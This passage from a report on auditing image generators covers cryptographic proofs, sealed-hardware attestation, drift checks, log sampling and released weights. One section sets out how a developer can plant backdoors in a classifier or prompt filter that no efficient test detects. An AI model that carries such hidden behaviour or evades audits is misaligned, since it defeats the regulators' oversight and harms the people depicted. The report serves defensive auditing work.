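A proven count of zero can still be wrong if the detector made mistakes. The protocol also lets training start from a public model, and the proof doesn't cover the data used to train that model. The protocol hides the weights but reveals the network's design, and it doesn't protect against someone planting misleading examples in the training data.

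Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, but image generators are much larger. Proving one training step on one picture took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes for a small classifier, depending on the precision. At the faster speed, a single machine would need about 1,500 years to prove one training pass over a billion pictures.

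Proving a measurement on the finished model is much more practical. Xia and colleagues describe a method that proves how well a committed language model performs on inputs the auditor chose, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds. An image company could perhaps use the same idea to return PAIA-style errors on the examiner's reference images, with a proof that the errors came from the committed weights. The regulator would then not have to trust the company to run the right model.

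### Tests in sealed hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) replaces long proofs with processors that have a protected area, which even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The company loads its model into that area, and the examiner loads the test. The processor computes fingerprints of both, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties the results to the fingerprints. Anyone can check the signature with the help of the processor's manufacturer.

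Running the test on secure hardware shows which model produced the results. The company keeps its weights private, and the examiner can keep the prompts private too. Xia and colleagues describe the hardware as fast, so it could handle the tens of thousands of pictures that a strict test requires. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and *Attestable Audits* itself cites a practical attack on this kind of hardware.

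A signed test still doesn't show that customers get the tested model. To show that, the company would also have to run the service, including its filters, on the same kind of hardware and attach a signed fingerprint to each picture. This is probably the most realistic way to link the test to the service for large commercial models, if companies will accept it.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost for an image generator |
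|---|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | The examiner tested the file the company committed to | Whether the service runs that file | Negligible |
| Proof for a picture | The committed weights produced it | Pictures without proofs; filters, unless the proof includes them | Minutes to hours per picture, by rough estimate |
| Proof about training data | The model came from the committed data, and the examiner's calculation on that data gave this answer | Detector errors; data behind pre-trained parts | Impractical at full scale |
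| Test in sealed hardware | This model gave these results in this test | Whether the service runs the same model; flaws in the chip | Probably close to that of an ordinary test |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for occasional audits that shouldn't depend on trusting hardware, and sampling for services with heavy traffic.

### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

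Even if the tested model is identical to the deployed one, the developer may have hidden something in both. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest developer can give a classifier a hidden behaviour that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test is one that finishes in a reasonable time even as the problem grows. Trying every possible input could reveal the behaviour, but would take too long to be practical.

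The proof covers two settings. If the examiner can only send inputs and see the outputs, it applies to any classifier, provided secure digital signatures exist. Most cryptographers accept that assumption, and online banking depends on it. If the examiner also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain training methods. With these, the developer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and still hide the behaviour, as long as they control the random numbers used in training.

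Goldwasser and colleagues did not study image generators, so their theorem doesn't show that every generator could hide a forbidden concept in this way. But many prompt filters are classifiers, and a hidden behaviour in the filter could matter even if the image model had none.

No number of clean pictures can rule out a behaviour that a capable developer has deliberately hidden, and even access to the weights may not be enough. A certificate of absence should therefore say that the examiner found no way to produce the concept within a stated budget, and that this assumes the developer didn't hide one. That assumption may be reasonable for a company with a reputation to lose, but it is much less so for the anonymous maker of an undressing app.

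The theorem concerns deliberate concealment, so testing is still worthwhile for failures like Grok's, which produced sexualised pictures in response to ordinary requests. Public random numbers would also limit the developer's freedom, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues already use them to fix the order of the training pictures. An image filter built by another company is a more practical protection, because it can judge the finished picture regardless of what triggered it.

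### Checking again after the first report

An examiner can't repeat every large test each week but can run a small comparison. Generating ten pictures for each of 25 harmless prompts makes 250 a week, or 13,000 a year. That is less than a quarter of the 58,000 images needed to certify a model against a user with a thousand queries. At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly comparisons would raise two or three false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to a second comparison before anyone accuses the company of wrongdoing.

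If the second comparison confirms the change, the examiner can repeat the full test for the forbidden concept. If they have the weights of both versions, *DriftScope* (2026) can help them choose other prompts, because it searches for the words on which a modified diffusion model differs most from the original. The regulator could also require companies to announce updates, and use the weekly comparison to find unannounced ones.

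Sampled logs show what customers actually request, and can record which safeguard stopped each refused request. They also contain names, private fantasies and photographs of people who never agreed to be included. Giving a regulator thousands of these records in order to protect privacy would itself expose private information about customers and the people pictured.

The company could start by running an agreed classifier over a random sample of the log, preferably in sealed hardware, and releasing only the counts. Trained staff would then look at individual records only where the classifier had flagged something serious. The examiner can check the log for gaps by making requests as an ordinary customer and then looking for them in the log. These should include some requests that the service ought to refuse, since a company has most reason to leave those out.

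Complaint records contain fewer users' requests and are cheaper to review. They are useful for choosing prompts and for checking how the company met its duty to correct reported misuse, but they are a poor measure of how often failures occur. Many people never learn that somebody has made a picture of them, and complaints rise after a news story even if the system hasn't changed. A fall in complaints could mean that safeguards have improved or that the complaint form has become harder to find.

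Weekly comparisons and a review of complaints are probably enough for a small service that draws classroom posters. The cost and intrusion of sampled logs are easier to justify for a service that edits photographs of real people for millions of users, where one loosened filter could harm thousands before the next annual audit.

### When anyone can change the model

Once a company releases its weights, anyone can run the hash function on the file they downloaded and check that its fingerprint matches that of the file the examiner tested. An altered copy will have a different fingerprint, but nobody can tell from the fingerprint whether somebody trained the copy on watercolours or restored a forbidden concept.

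A claim about a service can cover what customers get. For example, a tester could report that the service returned images of cigarettes in fewer than 0.1% of tested requests made through the app and the programming interface between 1 and 30 June. Nobody can make that kind of claim about released weights, because no one controls which version people use or whether they keep the filters.

The publisher can still make a claim about the original file and the work needed to change it. For example, it could say that none of the listed methods produced a cigarette, and that restoring the concept took at least six hours of training on one graphics processor. The first finding stays true of that file, but the second becomes outdated as soon as somebody shares an add-on that restores the concept. The examiner therefore has to keep watching the sites where people share add-ons, even though the model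 hasn't changed.
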